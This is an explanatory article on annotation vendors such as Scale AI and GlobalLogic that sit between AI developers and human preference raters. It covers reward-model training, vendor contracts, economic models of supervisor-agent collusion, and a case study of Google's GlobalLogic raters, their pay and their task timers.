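# Annotation vendors between AI developers and human raters

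## How a vendor comes to stand between an AI developer and its raters

Annotation vendors are companies that supply AI developers with human judgments. A developer such as Google or OpenAI needs people, called raters, to read its model's answers and record which are better, but it rarely employs them itself. It buys the judgments from a vendor such as Scale AI, GlobalLogic, Surge AI or Mercor, which recruits the raters, sets their pace, pays them and checks their work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method that uses these judgments, ranks collecting them among the most opaque parts of the process.

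### What a comparison teaches a model

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people who read two answers to the same question can say which they prefer. Lambert says a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A piece of preference data records one such comparison. It contains the question (the prompt), the two answers and the rater's verdict. Both answers may be wrong, so the verdict shows only which one the rater thought was better.

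During training a model writes many more answers than people could read, so the developer trains a second model to predict the raters' verdicts. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a score r. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted chance depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of one point, and 88% with a gap of two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice.

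Suppose the reward model already scores answer A two points above answer B. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13 and the scores barely change. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.13 and the scores move closer together, in an adjustment about seven times as large. The calculation is the same whether the rater noticed a real flaw in A or clicked at random. The developer then uses the reward model in place of the raters to score new answers, and its training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

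### The path of one label

Developers seldom publish how they buy preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception, as it describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons through two outside vendors.

NVIDIA took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, had 17 language models write answers, and paired answers from different models. It also supplied the rating guidelines, which included an instruction to mark down answers in the wrong language. At this stage the developer sees everything, including which model wrote each answer.

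The vendor then decides which rater gets the pair. Scale AI found and managed the raters for general, science and programming questions, and a firm called Translated did the same for 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions took part.

Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers. Each rater either chose one of six verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither as valid. They also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The rules allowed web searches but banned language models, though nobody can tell from the label alone whether a rater complied with the ban.

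Raters see less of the chain than anyone else in it. They are given the prompt, the answers, the instructions and often a timer. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and its competitors. Outlier gives customers and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and most raters do not know who the customer is. One said that Outlier forbids them even to discuss their guesses about this. Secrecy varies by vendor, and raters who work on Google products through GlobalLogic or Telus generally know that Google is the customer.

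A reviewer then audits quality by checking a sample of the labels. Vendors may also mix in golden questions, which have known answers but look like any other task. The reviewer usually works for the vendor, so the vendor is checking the quality of what it sells. The vendor also holds the individual records of who judged what, how long it took, and how each person did on the checks.

The raters themselves often know little about those records. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found that only 14% thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. (The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the percentages describe the people who answered and may not fit the whole workforce.)

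Labels then go back to the developer with figures summarizing their quality. A common one is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues report a high weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to their own filtering. For each pair, they kept the three verdicts closest to each other, and they discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points on the scale. A kappa calculated after such filtering is weak evidence of how much the raters agreed before it.

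NVIDIA averaged the remaining judgments, excluded ties, and trained reward models on the rest. The best model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, roughly ten points above the previous record. This shows that data bought through vendors can be useful.

The same dataset may also show a vendor's influence on its raters. Verdicts from Scale AI's raters cluster around one answer being "better", while those from Translated's raters cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because each vendor had its own kinds of question. NVIDIA had several verdicts and written reasons for every pair, but still had to guess how Scale AI had trained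 the raters.

A developer can also judge a vendor by results. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, reports that model companies there now run ablations (training with and without a supplier's data to see what it adds) and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be bad. The developer finds a bad batch only after paying for it and training on it, and the test doesn't show which raters or instructions were at fault.

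### Why developers buy instead of hiring

Speed and reach are the obvious reasons to use a vendor. To repeat NVIDIA's project in-house, a company would have to find, screen and pay people in 77 countries, each with its own payroll rules, for work that might last a few months. A vendor already has the applicants, screening tests and payment system.

A developer's need for raters also varies: it wants many while it is preparing a model and may want almost none a month later. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that labeling companies' customers have cut their spending from time to time. A vendor can pass such a cut on to its raters. Outlier's terms of service, for example, contain no promise of work. Raters therefore bear much of the cost of the developer's flexibility. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their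 computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

That flexibility has limits. Lambert describes vendors that book scarce experts weeks ahead, favor customers with large budgets or famous names, and cannot easily postpone a project when the developer wants to wait.

Using a vendor also distances the developer from an employer's duties. According to the ethics statement of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI calculates the raters' pay, and its support staff review complaints and pay disputes. Many vendors class their raters as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. Raters in California sued Scale AI over pay and dismissals, and AlgorithmWatch's account of three such cases mentions the developers only as customers. However, using a vendor does not always shield the customer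 from lawsuits. Content moderators in Kenya who worked for Samasource on Facebook material sued Facebook's parent company, Meta.

It is hard to establish how much this last motive matters. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which treat it as central, are parties to the dispute. A developer that needs physicians one month and Polish speakers the next would probably use a vendor for recruitment and screening alone.

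### Three kinds of vendor

On an open crowd platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, customers post tasks and anyone who qualifies can take them. The platform runs the accounts and payments, while the customer handles most of the instructions and checking. A developer that buys this way therefore gets the least help but sees the work most directly.

Managed outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic and Telus assign raters to a customer's project, track their times and accuracy, and are responsible to the customer for the result. Some raters are employees, often part-time. Part-time employees in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned a median of $14.60 an hour. Other raters come through staffing agencies, which supply them to the vendor and keep part of the pay rate.

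Marketplaces for experts have grown fastest in recent years. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and micro1 as "labor middlemen" that place lawyers, programmers and bankers with AI developers at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney.

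Advertised rates are a poor guide to ordinary pay. One Outlier rater in Britain started at $15 an hour, but a quarter of that rater's hours over three months were unpaid training. The categories also overlap. Scale AI manages whole projects for developers such as NVIDIA and also runs Outlier. Recruiting may go through yet another company. In a Verge story excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, a job seeker clicks on a LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles and ends up at Mercor.

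### The size of the trade

Most vendors are private companies, and the published financial figures come from leaks and analysts' estimates. The Information reported in 2026 that Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training, had nearly doubled its annualized revenue from that work since January. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026) repeats The Information's figure for Mercor. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* compares several other vendors, and Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate for Surge AI.

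| Vendor | Reported revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | annualized | Sacra |
| Surge AI | about $1.2 billion | 2024 | Huxiu |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion | annualized, 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $614 million | first half of 2026 | 茄子 |
| micro1 | $300 million | annualized, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Sacra |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Sacra |

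The totals cover different periods, so they can't be added precisely, but the trade clearly takes in several billion dollars a year. Some of the totals are gross, so they include money that vendors pass on to raters. None of them separates preference data from the firms' other products, which include rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring an answer), expert-written tasks and simulated workplaces in which a model can practice.

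Demand also comes from China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US labeling firms.

### What the contract pays for

Contracts between developers and vendors are rarely public. Lambert sketches a small one in which the developer pays about $500,000 for six weeks of preference data, delivered in weekly batches. The two sides first agree on detailed instructions. The developer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches, while everyone is still learning, and hopes that by the fourth or fifth week the data is visibly improving the model. Lambert also writes that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

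Whether a vendor earns more from fast or slow work depends on the unit of payment. Suppose a developer pays $10 for each accepted comparison and the vendor pays raters $30 an hour (the figures are invented). If a rater completes four comparisons an hour, each costs the vendor $7.50 in wages and leaves $2.50. At six an hour, each costs $5 and leaves $5, so the vendor's margin doubles while the developer's bill stays the same. If the vendor instead bills $45 for each hour of rater work, it keeps $15 an hour at any speed, so it earns more from the same batch when the work is slow.

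Vendors can pass the pressure of a per-task price on to raters. On some Outlier projects, a task expires when its timer runs out, and the rater is not paid for the time already spent on it.

Rework clauses, which make the vendor redo rejected labels at its own expense, are supposed to discourage hurried work. If the developer in the same example rejects a share r of hurried comparisons, and rejects redone ones at the same rate, each accepted comparison costs the vendor $5 / (1 − r) in wages. At a 10% rejection rate, that is $5.56, still well below the $7.50 for careful work. Careful work becomes cheaper only when the developer rejects more than a third of hurried comparisons, and few developers check closely enough to reject that many.

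An acceptance threshold sets the share of checked labels that must be right. One GlobalLogic rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the required accuracy was 97%, measured against documents that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge. When a label records a preference, it can only be "right" by matching the reviewer's, so the threshold rewards raters for guessing the reviewer's opinion. A former Outlier rater complained that the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective".

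Deadlines give the vendor an incentive to deliver a full batch on the agreed day. They are tight because preference data is most useful when the answers come from the model now in training, and a late batch may contain comparisons of answers from a version that the developer has already replaced. Tight deadlines also leave the developer less time to inspect the data.

Huxiu reports an extreme case from China, in which a 5 million yuan order passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the items had careful labels and the other 95% were padding. The round numbers look more like an insider's estimate than a count, but the pattern makes sense if buyers check the start of a delivery most closely.

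All of these terms involve three interests. Throughput, the number of tasks completed per hour or week, determines how soon the vendor can invoice and, where pay is per task, how much the rater earns. Gross margin, the share of the vendor's revenue left after raters' pay and other direct costs, rises whenever a fixed-price task takes less paid time. Passing the quality audit gets the batch accepted and keeps the rater on the project, even when the labels are wrong in ways the audit does not catch.

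## A model of a supplier that inspects its own work

A vendor sells labels and also reports how good they are. Economists have studied this kind of arrangement since the 1980s, mostly with factory foremen and defense contractors in mind. Much of the later work builds on a model that Jean Tirole set out in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. Tirole argued that a company with a supervisor in the middle is more than two ordinary contracts, because the supervisor and the person being supervised can both gain by misleading the company that pays them. Economists call this collusion, even without an explicit agreement.

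### Who sees what

Tirole's hierarchy has a principal at the top (in labeling, the developer), a supervisor in the middle (the vendor) and an agent at the bottom (the rater). Only the agent does productive work, and it chooses how hard to work. The supervisor sees some evidence of that effort and reports on it. The principal sees the report and an "outcome", which is any result everyone can see that tends to be better when the agent works harder.

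The agent likes income and dislikes effort. The supervisor cares only about income, and Tirole leaves out the effort of checking. The agent and the supervisor are both risk-averse, so they would accept a lower average income to avoid uncertainty. The principal cares only about average income.

When payments are open, all three parties know every contract before they sign, and pay depends only on the outcome and the report. Hidden payments pass between the supervisor and the agent, and the principal either cannot see them or cannot prove what they were for.

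If the principal can see every payment, including what the supervisor passes on to the agent, it can easily get an honest report. It pays the supervisor a fixed fee and makes only the agent's pay depend on the report. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal learns as much as if it had inspected the work itself. The result is the same whether the principal pays the agent directly or through the supervisor.

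### The contractor who counts faulty pieces

Tirole's main example is a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal can see that the pieces have arrived but cannot tie pay to their true quality. A contractor, who has hired the worker as a subcontractor, inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty pieces. The contractor can understate this number but not overstate it, because the worker could challenge an inflated count.

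The principal would like to pay less when the contractor reports more faults, in the hope that the contractor will pass the penalty on. But suppose the contractor signs with the subcontractor after signing with the principal, and the principal has set no conditions on the second contract. The incentive then fails in four steps:

1. Let s be the true number of faulty pieces in the sample, and w(r) the principal's payment for a report of r faults. The contractor can report any number from 0 to s.
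2. Contractor and subcontractor together earn most if the contractor picks the best-paid report in that range. Their joint income is W(s), the largest value of w(r) for r between 0 and s.
3. A larger s only adds reports to choose from, so W(s) never falls when there are more faults.
4. Effort reduces faults, so it can never raise the joint income, and it costs the subcontractor something. The two do best with a subcontract under which the subcontractor makes as little effort as possible and they share the principal's payment.

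Under every payment schedule w, the contractor sends whichever report pays best and makes minimal effort, so the principal cannot solve the problem by changing the bonus. The principal therefore learns nothing useful from the report, and the best it can do is pay a flat price and save the cost of the inspection. With open contracts, it could have had all the contractor's information for an ordinary fee.

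The outcome depends on the order in which the contracts are signed. If all three parties sign together, the principal can make the main contract conditional on a subcontract that gives the contractor a fixed margin and cuts the subcontractor's pay for each fault. If the subcontract comes later, the contractor and subcontractor can write it to cancel the penalty. Tirole notes that US defense officials seldom let prime contractors arrange subcontracts freely, though he concedes that the purpose may have been to make contractors supervise harder. Labeling often looks more like the second case. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project, for instance, Scale AI calculated the raters' pay.

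### The same problem in a batch of labels

Suppose a developer pays 100 for a batch that the vendor reports as clean and 60 for one that it reports as faulty. Judging the batch carefully costs the rater 20 in time and concentration. Careful batches are always clean and careless ones always faulty, and the vendor can tell which is which. (All the figures are invented.)

| Rater's work | Vendor's report | Developer pays | Cost of care | Left for vendor and rater |
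|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Clean | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Careless | Faulty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Careless | Clean | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A vendor that always told the truth would keep more from careful work (80) than from careless work (60). But it can keep 100 by working carelessly and falsely reporting the batch as clean. Doubling the price of a clean batch to 200 doesn't remove this incentive, since careless work with a false report would then leave the vendor 200 and careful work 180.

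The vendor and rater do not have to discuss any of this. For example, the vendor might pay 30 for a careful batch, leaving the rater 10 after the cost of care and the vendor 70. If the vendor then cuts the rate to 20 and stops questioning work that comes back suspiciously fast, the rater skips the care and keeps 20 per batch while the vendor keeps 80, so each gains 10.

The solution that works with open payments is vulnerable to hidden ones. Under it, the developer gives the vendor a flat 50 and pays the rater directly, 50 for a clean batch and 10 for a faulty one. A careless rater whose batch passes as clean is still 20 better off than a careful one, and can share that gain with the vendor if they have a hidden way to do so. Tirole proves that hidden payments hurt the principal, here the developer, exactly as much as a late subcontract does.

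Collusion does not necessarily make the vendor or the rater rich. A developer that expects careless work will offer only what careless work is worth to it, and competition among vendors and raters can push their earnings down to what they could get elsewhere. The careful work that the developer would gladly have paid for does not get done.

### What the developer can check for itself

The contractor's report is worthless because the principal sees only the delivery. Tirole points out that the result changes if the principal can observe some outcome related to quality. The principal can then tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome, which gives the supervisor a reason to press the agent for better work.

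Suppose the developer in the batch example runs its own test, which catches a faulty batch with probability q and never rejects a clean one. The developer pays 60 instead of 100 for a batch that it catches. A supplier that works carelessly and reports the batch as clean then keeps 100 − 40q on average, compared with 80 for careful work. Careful work is more profitable only if the test catches more than half of faulty batches (q > 1/2).

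A heavier penalty lowers that figure. Suppose that, instead of the cut of 40, a failed test costs the vendor future business worth 200. Meta's changes of vendor are a real example of such a loss. Care then pays if 200q exceeds 20, so q must be above 1/10. In general, q must exceed the cost of care divided by the loss from being caught. A developer with a weak test can still get careful work if the vendor has a lot to lose. A vendor has much less to lose if it expects the contract to end next month or if its customer has no other vendor to use.

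Tirole's other exception is a supervisor that bears the whole result. Suppose a careful batch earns the developer 150 and a careless one 90. The vendor pays the developer a fixed sum and keeps whatever the batch earns. Before the fixed sum, a careful batch now leaves the vendor 130 and a careless one 90, so the vendor will make sure the rater is careful. The vendor also has no reason to deceive the developer, because the developer's income no longer depends on the report.

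This requires a supervisor that does not mind risk and a monetary outcome that captures everything the principal cares about. Labeling fits poorly because a model's revenue depends on many batches from several suppliers and on the developer's own engineering and marketing, so nobody can say how much one batch earned. The ablations that Chinese model companies run on suppliers' data come closer to Tirole's first exception, because they give the developer a noisy outcome of its own.

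### Evidence that a vendor can hide but not forge

So far the vendor's report has been what economists call soft information, a statement the developer cannot verify. Hard information comes with proof, which a supervisor may be able to hide but cannot fabricate.

*Incentives in Hierarchies*, Mookherjee's 2009 survey of this literature, explains the model in Tirole's 1986 article, which uses hard information. Conditions make the agent's work either easy or difficult, and only the agent always knows which. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. When the work is easy, the agent wants the supervisor to hide any proof, because the principal would otherwise pay less for the same output. The principal responds by rewarding the supervisor for producing such proof and by weakening the agent's bonuses, so that the agent gains less from a bribe. Both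 measures cost the principal something, and the agent may work less hard, but hiring the supervisor is still worthwhile if the supervisor's fee is low enough.

In that article, the supervisor looks for proof of the agent's circumstances. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) instead studies a supervisor who monitors effort directly, which is closer to a vendor checking how carefully a rater works. It finds that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it.

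The batch example suggests why. Suppose the developer pays 100 for a batch with proof of careful work and 60 for any other batch. The vendor then gains nothing by hiding proof of careless work, since the batch earns 60 either way, and would lose 40 by hiding proof of careful work. In a companion paper, Kessler compared several ways of monitoring and found that collusion added a cost only when the supervisor could falsify the evidence.

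Economists disagree about how much soft information is worth. In *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, Baliga found that hiring a supervisor can still benefit the principal when the supervisor's reports are unverifiable and all three parties can collude. In *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, Cont found that soft information is worth as much as hard information, which nobody can forge, only in the limiting case where the supervisor learns either the exact truth or nothing. When the supervisor's signal can be wrong, the principal does better with hard information. Both papers concern what an agent knows about its costs or type, so neither overturns Tirole's result for the faulty pieces.

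A vendor's statement that a batch is 97% accurate is soft evidence. Several separate verdicts on the same pair of answers, with times and written reasons, are harder evidence, especially if the developer runs the software that records them. A vendor that runs the software could alter the records. Even a genuine record may mislead, since a rater can leave a task open for ten minutes without reading the answers.

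### Buying through the vendor or dealing with raters directly

A developer worried about collusion might contract directly with the raters and keep the vendor only as an inspector. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, asked whether such a change helps. In their model, the agent hides its production cost, which is either high or low, rather than its effort. The supervisor gets an imperfect signal of that cost, and the principal sees neither the cost nor the signal.

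They compared two arrangements. In one, the principal signs with both supervisor and agent, but the supervisor can offer the agent a secret deal about what each will report. In the other, the principal signs only with the supervisor, which then hires the agent. They proved that the principal does equally well in both.

The proof depends on the supervisor's uncertainty about the agent's cost. A low-cost agent can pretend to be a high-cost one, so the supervisor must leave it some profit or accept a less efficient deal. This makes collusion harder, which helps the principal. Signing with the agent directly gives the principal one additional power, to set what the agent earns if it refuses the secret deal. But raising that amount makes collusion easier, so the principal wants to keep it as low as possible, which subcontracting already does.

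They also found that the principal benefits most from a supervisor whose signal is informative but imperfect. If the signal is pure noise, the supervisor adds nothing. If it is perfect, the supervisor can pay the agent exactly its cost. The two then behave like a single firm that knows its own costs, and the principal is no better off than if it had hired the agent without a supervisor. This also explains how soft information can have value in their model, since it becomes useless only when the supervisor and agent know the same things.

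Later work shows that the equivalence depends on the model's assumptions. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that the supervisor and agent always keep their secret deal, but note that direct contracting does better if such deals sometimes fail or if enough supervisors are honest. Mookherjee describes a model by Celik, with three possible costs and a different kind of signal, in which subcontracting is strictly worse. In Motta's model, which the survey also covers, the agent can choose a contract without a supervisor, much like an amnesty for people who report themselves. Under direct contracting, this option eliminates collusion if the supervisor and agent cannot collude over whether to take part.

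Delegation can also be preferable when the principal can handle only simple contracts or a limited number of messages. In models reviewed by Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, a manager in the middle can then act on details that the principal's own contract would ignore. A developer that needs judgments on Polish poetry and cardiology in the same week is plausibly in the principal's position.

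A developer that takes over the raters' contracts but still relies on the vendor's reports may therefore gain little. Motta's result suggests that it would gain more by hearing from raters independently of the vendor, for example by letting them flag rushed work without losing their pay. This is an extrapolation, because Motta's agents reveal costs, while raters would reveal a lack of care.

### What each extra tier costs

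Extra tiers can be expensive even when nobody lies about quality. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, found that private information makes a hierarchy more costly to run the further the people who have the information are from the person who decides. Each tier must receive a rent, meaning income beyond what it needs to take part, and a firm with many tiers may be unable to compete. Mookherjee traces the result to limited liability, a rule that no contract may leave the firm in the middle with a loss.

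This example again uses invented figures, and its setting is simpler than McAfee and McMillan's. A completed task is worth 50 to the developer. Raters' costs are spread evenly between 20 and 40, and only the rater knows the true figure. If the developer makes the rater a single offer, its best price is 35. Three in four raters accept, so the developer gains 11.25 per offer on average.

If a vendor sits between the developer and the raters, the developer's best offer to the vendor is still 35. But the vendor also wants a margin and does best by offering raters 27.50, which only 37.5% accept. Adding a staffing agency between the vendor and the raters halves that share again.

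| Chain | Rater is offered | Raters who accept | Developer's average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and rater | 35.00 | 75% | 11.25 |
| With a vendor | 27.50 | 37.5% | 5.63 |
| With a vendor and an agency | 23.75 | 18.75% | 2.81 |

The problem would disappear if the vendor could bear losses. The developer could charge it 11.25 up front for each task and pay it the full 50 on completion. The vendor would then choose to offer raters 35, as the developer would have done. It would break even on average but lose 11.25 whenever a rater refused the task. Under limited liability the developer cannot impose that loss, so the vendor keeps its margin and fewer raters accept.

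Bouvard and colleagues also describe work that challenges the idea that tiers must be costly. In some models, a hierarchy loses nothing if the principal subsidizes what the middle firm passes down or can see the terms of the subcontract, though developers often don't see what raters receive. Mookherjee adds that the middle firm must sign before it learns the costs below it and must be able to absorb losses, which suits large corporations with plenty of capital. A vendor with a billion dollars in revenue might qualify, but a small staffing agency probably would not.

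The example covers only how many raters accept, not how well they work. A low rate may also attract people who plan to hurry, but that would be an additional problem of hidden effort, which McAfee and McMillan's result does not establish.

### How well the models fit labeling

A preference has no certain right answer, unlike a machined piece, which is either faulty or sound. Two careful people may disagree about which of two replies is better, so any test of a batch will reject some careful work. In the 100/60/20 example, care pays only if the developer's test rejects careless batches at least 50 percentage points more often than careful ones.

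A developer can learn a lot about a rater from a modest sample of comparisons, though very little from one disputed verdict. Suppose careful people agree with each other on 70% of comparisons, and a careless rater flips a coin and so agrees with them half the time. The developer's own staff re-judge ten comparisons and reject the batch if fewer than seven match. They will reject 83% of careless batches and 35% of careful ones, a gap of 48 points, which is just too small to make careful work worthwhile for the vendor. With 20 comparisons and a minimum of 13 matches, the figures are 87% and 23%, and the gap is large enough. The sample has to be random, and the vendor must not supply the people who re-judge it. The developer would also need a larger sample to catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, if that habit matches careful judgments more than half the time.

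Leniency is also harder to condemn when the right answer is uncertain. *Supervisory efficiency and collusion in a multiple-agent hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) models a supervisor whose evidence about two agents' effort can be wrong, so an honest report sometimes punishes people who worked hard. When supervision is moderately reliable, the principal does best with a contract that allows some collusion, because the collusion corrects some of these mistakes. A vendor that overlooks a rater's disagreement with a reviewer may be hiding poor work or protecting a thoughtful minority opinion.

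Raters seem unlikely to bribe vendors with cash, and Tirole expected most hidden payments to take other forms. In his examples, workers avoid making trouble for a foreman who covers for them, and defense contractors hire officials they have dealt with. Such exchanges usually depend on a long relationship in which each side can return a favor later.

*Non Monetary Collusion* (2025) examines when favors alone can support collusion. If the principal uses only the supervisor's reports about the agent, collusion does not arise because the two have no favors to trade. It can arise once the principal also uses the agent's reports about the supervisor. Developers seldom ask raters to assess the vendor, and many raters do not stay long, so trading favors is probably a minor part of the problem. The vendor's power over pay and pace matters more. A vendor whose price depends on clean reports can let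 raters hurry and keep part of the savings for itself, without trusting them to return a favor.

The vendor can also leave errors out of its report without lying if it doesn't check for them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to Tirole's model an arrangement in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The nearest equivalent in labeling would be a vendor that checks fewer tasks when a deadline is close. Its report may then be accurate about every task it checked.

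The model fits worst in how vendors treat raters. Tirole's contractor covers for the subcontractor, while vendors also dismiss people, reject their work and refuse to pay for expired tasks. Some of this is compatible with the model, since a vendor has good reason to remove raters whose mistakes the developer would notice, and much less reason to remove those whose carelessness passes every check. But a vendor may also gain by exaggerating faults, for instance if it withholds a rater's pay and delivers the label anyway. Tirole rules out exaggeration in the faulty-pieces example because the subcontractor can challenge the count, but raters who don't know the standard they must meet can't do that. He does mention elsewhere that a supervisor with the power to fire can use it for blackmail, and that principal and supervisor may collude against the agent.

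Tirole's supervisor only observes, whereas a vendor also chooses and trains the raters, so a bad batch reflects badly on its own work. Tirole suggests, without proving it, that a supervisor who has committed in advance to a level of supervision will be more eager to hide mistakes, because reporting one amounts to admitting that the supervision was inadequate. Avoiding that admission could motivate a vendor more than any favor from a rater.

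The proofs show what well-informed, self-interested parties would do under stated assumptions. Tirole's result for the faulty pieces applies to a principal that sees only delivery and a contractor free to set the subcontract. The equivalence result concerns hidden costs, so applying it to careless labeling is an analogy, as is treating a vendor and thousands of changing raters as two colluding parties. None of these papers measures how often real vendors misreport, and experiments on monitoring and auditors' pay are a better guide to how people behave. To apply the batch example to a real contract, a developer would need to know how much extra effort careful work takes, how often its own tests catch careless work and how much the vendor loses when they do.

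## Google and GlobalLogic: time limits, skip rules and layers of staffing agencies

Google pays several vendors to rate its AI products, including Accenture and, in the past, Appen. Reporters have looked most closely at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Its raters assess the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

Neither company has published the contract, and GlobalLogic has mostly declined to comment, so most of the evidence comes from raters' testimony and leaked documents. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a Guardian investigation, which Casilli (2025) reprints in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Other press reports agree with it on most points, but partly because they rely on some of the same raters. Rachael Sawyer and Ricardo Levario, who took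 part in a union campaign, each appear in more than one report.

### Four tiers

GlobalLogic's "generalist raters" had checked Google's search results for years before the company took on AI work. In May 2023 it added 25 "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer. When that was not enough, it turned to staffing agencies, which form a fourth tier between the vendor and the rater. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot* put the number of agencies at around 90 in June 2024, with many competing for GlobalLogic's business.

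Estimates of the workforce vary. Workers told the Guardian that the super raters alone once numbered almost 2,000. The Alphabet Workers Union counted about 1,800 GlobalLogic staff working on Google's AI products in February 2025, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025). Later counts were about 1,400 in May and 1,500 in September. A union organizer guesses that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten vendors.

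The best figures on how the staffing agencies affect pay come from Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarizes a WIRED report.

| Rater | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, starting pay in 2025 | $16 | Fraizer; Casilli |
| Super rater, starting pay in 2025 | $20–21 | Fraizer; Casilli |
| Super rater, early full-time hires | $28–32 | Outlook Business |
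| Super rater, hired later through an agency | $18–22 | Outlook Business |

The agency rates are 64% to 69% of the early full-time rates, which fits Fraizer's statement that agency workers made about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages. The gap of roughly $10 an hour may not all be the agency's margin, because GlobalLogic may have paid less for later raters. No report gives the price that GlobalLogic pays an agency.

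The fourth tier also made it harder to tell who owed the raters their wages. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a rater on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor about going 28 days without a paycheck while the agency and GlobalLogic each denied responsibility. Another rater, Mariangela Mihai, was never paid for the last few weeks of work. Recruiters had told some raters they would be working for Google or could expect to move there. An agency earns money by filling positions, so it has little reason to care about the quality of the labels.

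### Task timers

The shortest time limits in the press reports come from 2023, when Google was preparing Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, spoke to six contract workers and saw documents from Google's work at Appen and Accenture. Workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. At GlobalLogic, Sawyer described a ten-minute limit, and another rater's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months into the job.

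That second rater had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading two answers takes about four minutes. A 30-minute timer then leaves about 26 minutes for checking and rating, and a 15-minute timer leaves about 11, less than half as much. The rater could not finish reading both answers in three minutes, although the three-minute tasks may well have involved shorter ones.

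Mihai's team of four worked through an even higher volume, 12,000 items in four days. That is 750 items per person per day, or 38 seconds each over an eight-hour day. The pace might not matter if the items were quick sorting jobs, but it leaves too little time to check many facts, and a rating of a long answer would reflect little more than its opening lines and layout.

It is unclear who sets the timers. Google told Alba that its suppliers determine hours and tasks and that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google also disputed raters' claims that an automated system flagged them for missing time targets. At GlobalLogic, the vendor's own staff pressed raters to work faster. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in the fall of 2024, first heard that quality mattered more than quantity. Within days, team leaders asked why a task had taken an hour, and two months later a supervisor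 said to "just get the numbers done".

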